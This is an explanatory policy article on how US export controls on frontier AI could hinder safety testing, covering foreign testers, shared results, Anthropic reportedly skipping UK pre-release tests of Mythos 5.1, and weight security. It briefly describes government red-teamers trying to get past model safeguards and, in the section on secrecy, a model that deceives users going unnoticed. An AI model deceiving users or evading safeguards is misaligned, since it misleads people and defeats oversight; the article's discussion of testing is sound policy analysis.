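Companies do these tests in weeks, so a month is a long time to wait for permission. The laboratory could delay the release, use only American testers, test less or break the law. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign, so an all-American team might miss a risk. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorisations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

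American testers have a different worry, because the EAR forbid Americans to knowingly support the development of biological weapons anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues think an honest safety test should not count as support, but BIS has not said so explicitly. They recommend that BIS do so, and that both agencies create exceptions for approved organisations that screen their testers and keep records for the government to inspect.

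Controls could hinder publication in a similar way. A published paper on a model's weaknesses may be free of controls, but a company's confidential test results generally are not. Co-authors in different countries may have to exchange those results before they can decide what is safe to publish. Experts in the United States, Switzerland and Britain worked together on a recent paper in *Science* that exposed flaws in the screening of synthetic DNA orders that AI could exploit, and they helped to fix them. Under strict controls, such a group might need licences to share details of the flaws before it could fix them.

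### Losing outside testers

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 for the same testing, although it had given similar US organisations access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Bloomberg reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have access either.

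Anthropic's earlier cooperation with government researchers shows what it gave up. In September 2025 the company said it had shared models with them at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. The researchers tried to get past the protections, and Anthropic changed its defenses as a result. eWeek points out that testers can still find problems after a launch, but the company can no longer fix them before release.

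Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called Anthropic's reported decision to skip UK pre-release tests "just the start of what is to come". He said that a British strategy relying on the UK's testing institute for more than another two years was "unserious". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* gives the reasoning: Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, while foreign institutes depend on early access to American models.

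The June controls had ended two months before Mythos 5.1 came out, so they cannot have directly forbidden the British tests. The government's unpublished framework might restrict the tests, or Anthropic might have limited access to avoid another dispute or for reasons unrelated to export policy. The case suggests how controls could limit outside testing, though it doesn't yet prove that they have.

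The timing is unfortunate. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators who look for jailbreaks and other security problems need more access as models become more sophisticated. A tester who can only type questions into the finished product may not discover what the model would do with its safeguards removed.

### Would the changes make AI safer?

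Controls would probably make weights more secure at companies that now have weak internal rules. Screening, restricted access and logs would make it harder for a spy on the staff to copy a model and easier to find out who had done it. The government could help because it knows more than companies do about foreign intelligence services. These benefits come mainly from checking conduct and limiting access, not from excluding foreigners. A US citizen can also steal a model, so a company that relied on nationality would watch the wrong people.

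The threat of liability for a model's answers could also improve safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize the rules but think this threat should encourage companies to find out what their models can do before releasing them.

Controls might also slow the race to build stronger models. A company that expects a review has less to gain from rushing a release, especially if its competitors face the same wait. Fewer foreign customers would mean less money for chips, and fewer engineers would mean slower research. But a control that applied only to American companies would leave their foreign rivals free to catch up. Anthropic warned investors that stricter Western regulation might have this effect. A laboratory short of engineers would also have more reason to hand research over to AI, which could speed up the kind of progress that many supporters of a slowdown fear most.

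Secrecy is the greater danger to safety. If a company keeps its best model internal, fewer outsiders can discover that the model deceives users or that its safeguards fail. Staff divided by nationality may not see each other's results. The company also has less reason to report a problem if the report might trigger an order. A government review can replace some of this scrutiny, but the tests planned under the June order are classified and measure only hacking ability.

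Power would also become more concentrated. A few large laboratories can afford export lawyers, logging systems and separate teams, but a start-up may not be able to. The most capable models would go first to those laboratories, US agencies and the customers that officials approve. A hospital or newspaper outside that group could not use the models or check what others were doing with them.

The two sides disagree less over a narrow control than over a ban on foreign access. Officials could require strict protection for weights while giving vetted foreign staff and testers standing permission to work. That would keep most of the security benefit and let Britain's institute test a model before release without American officials approving each conversation.
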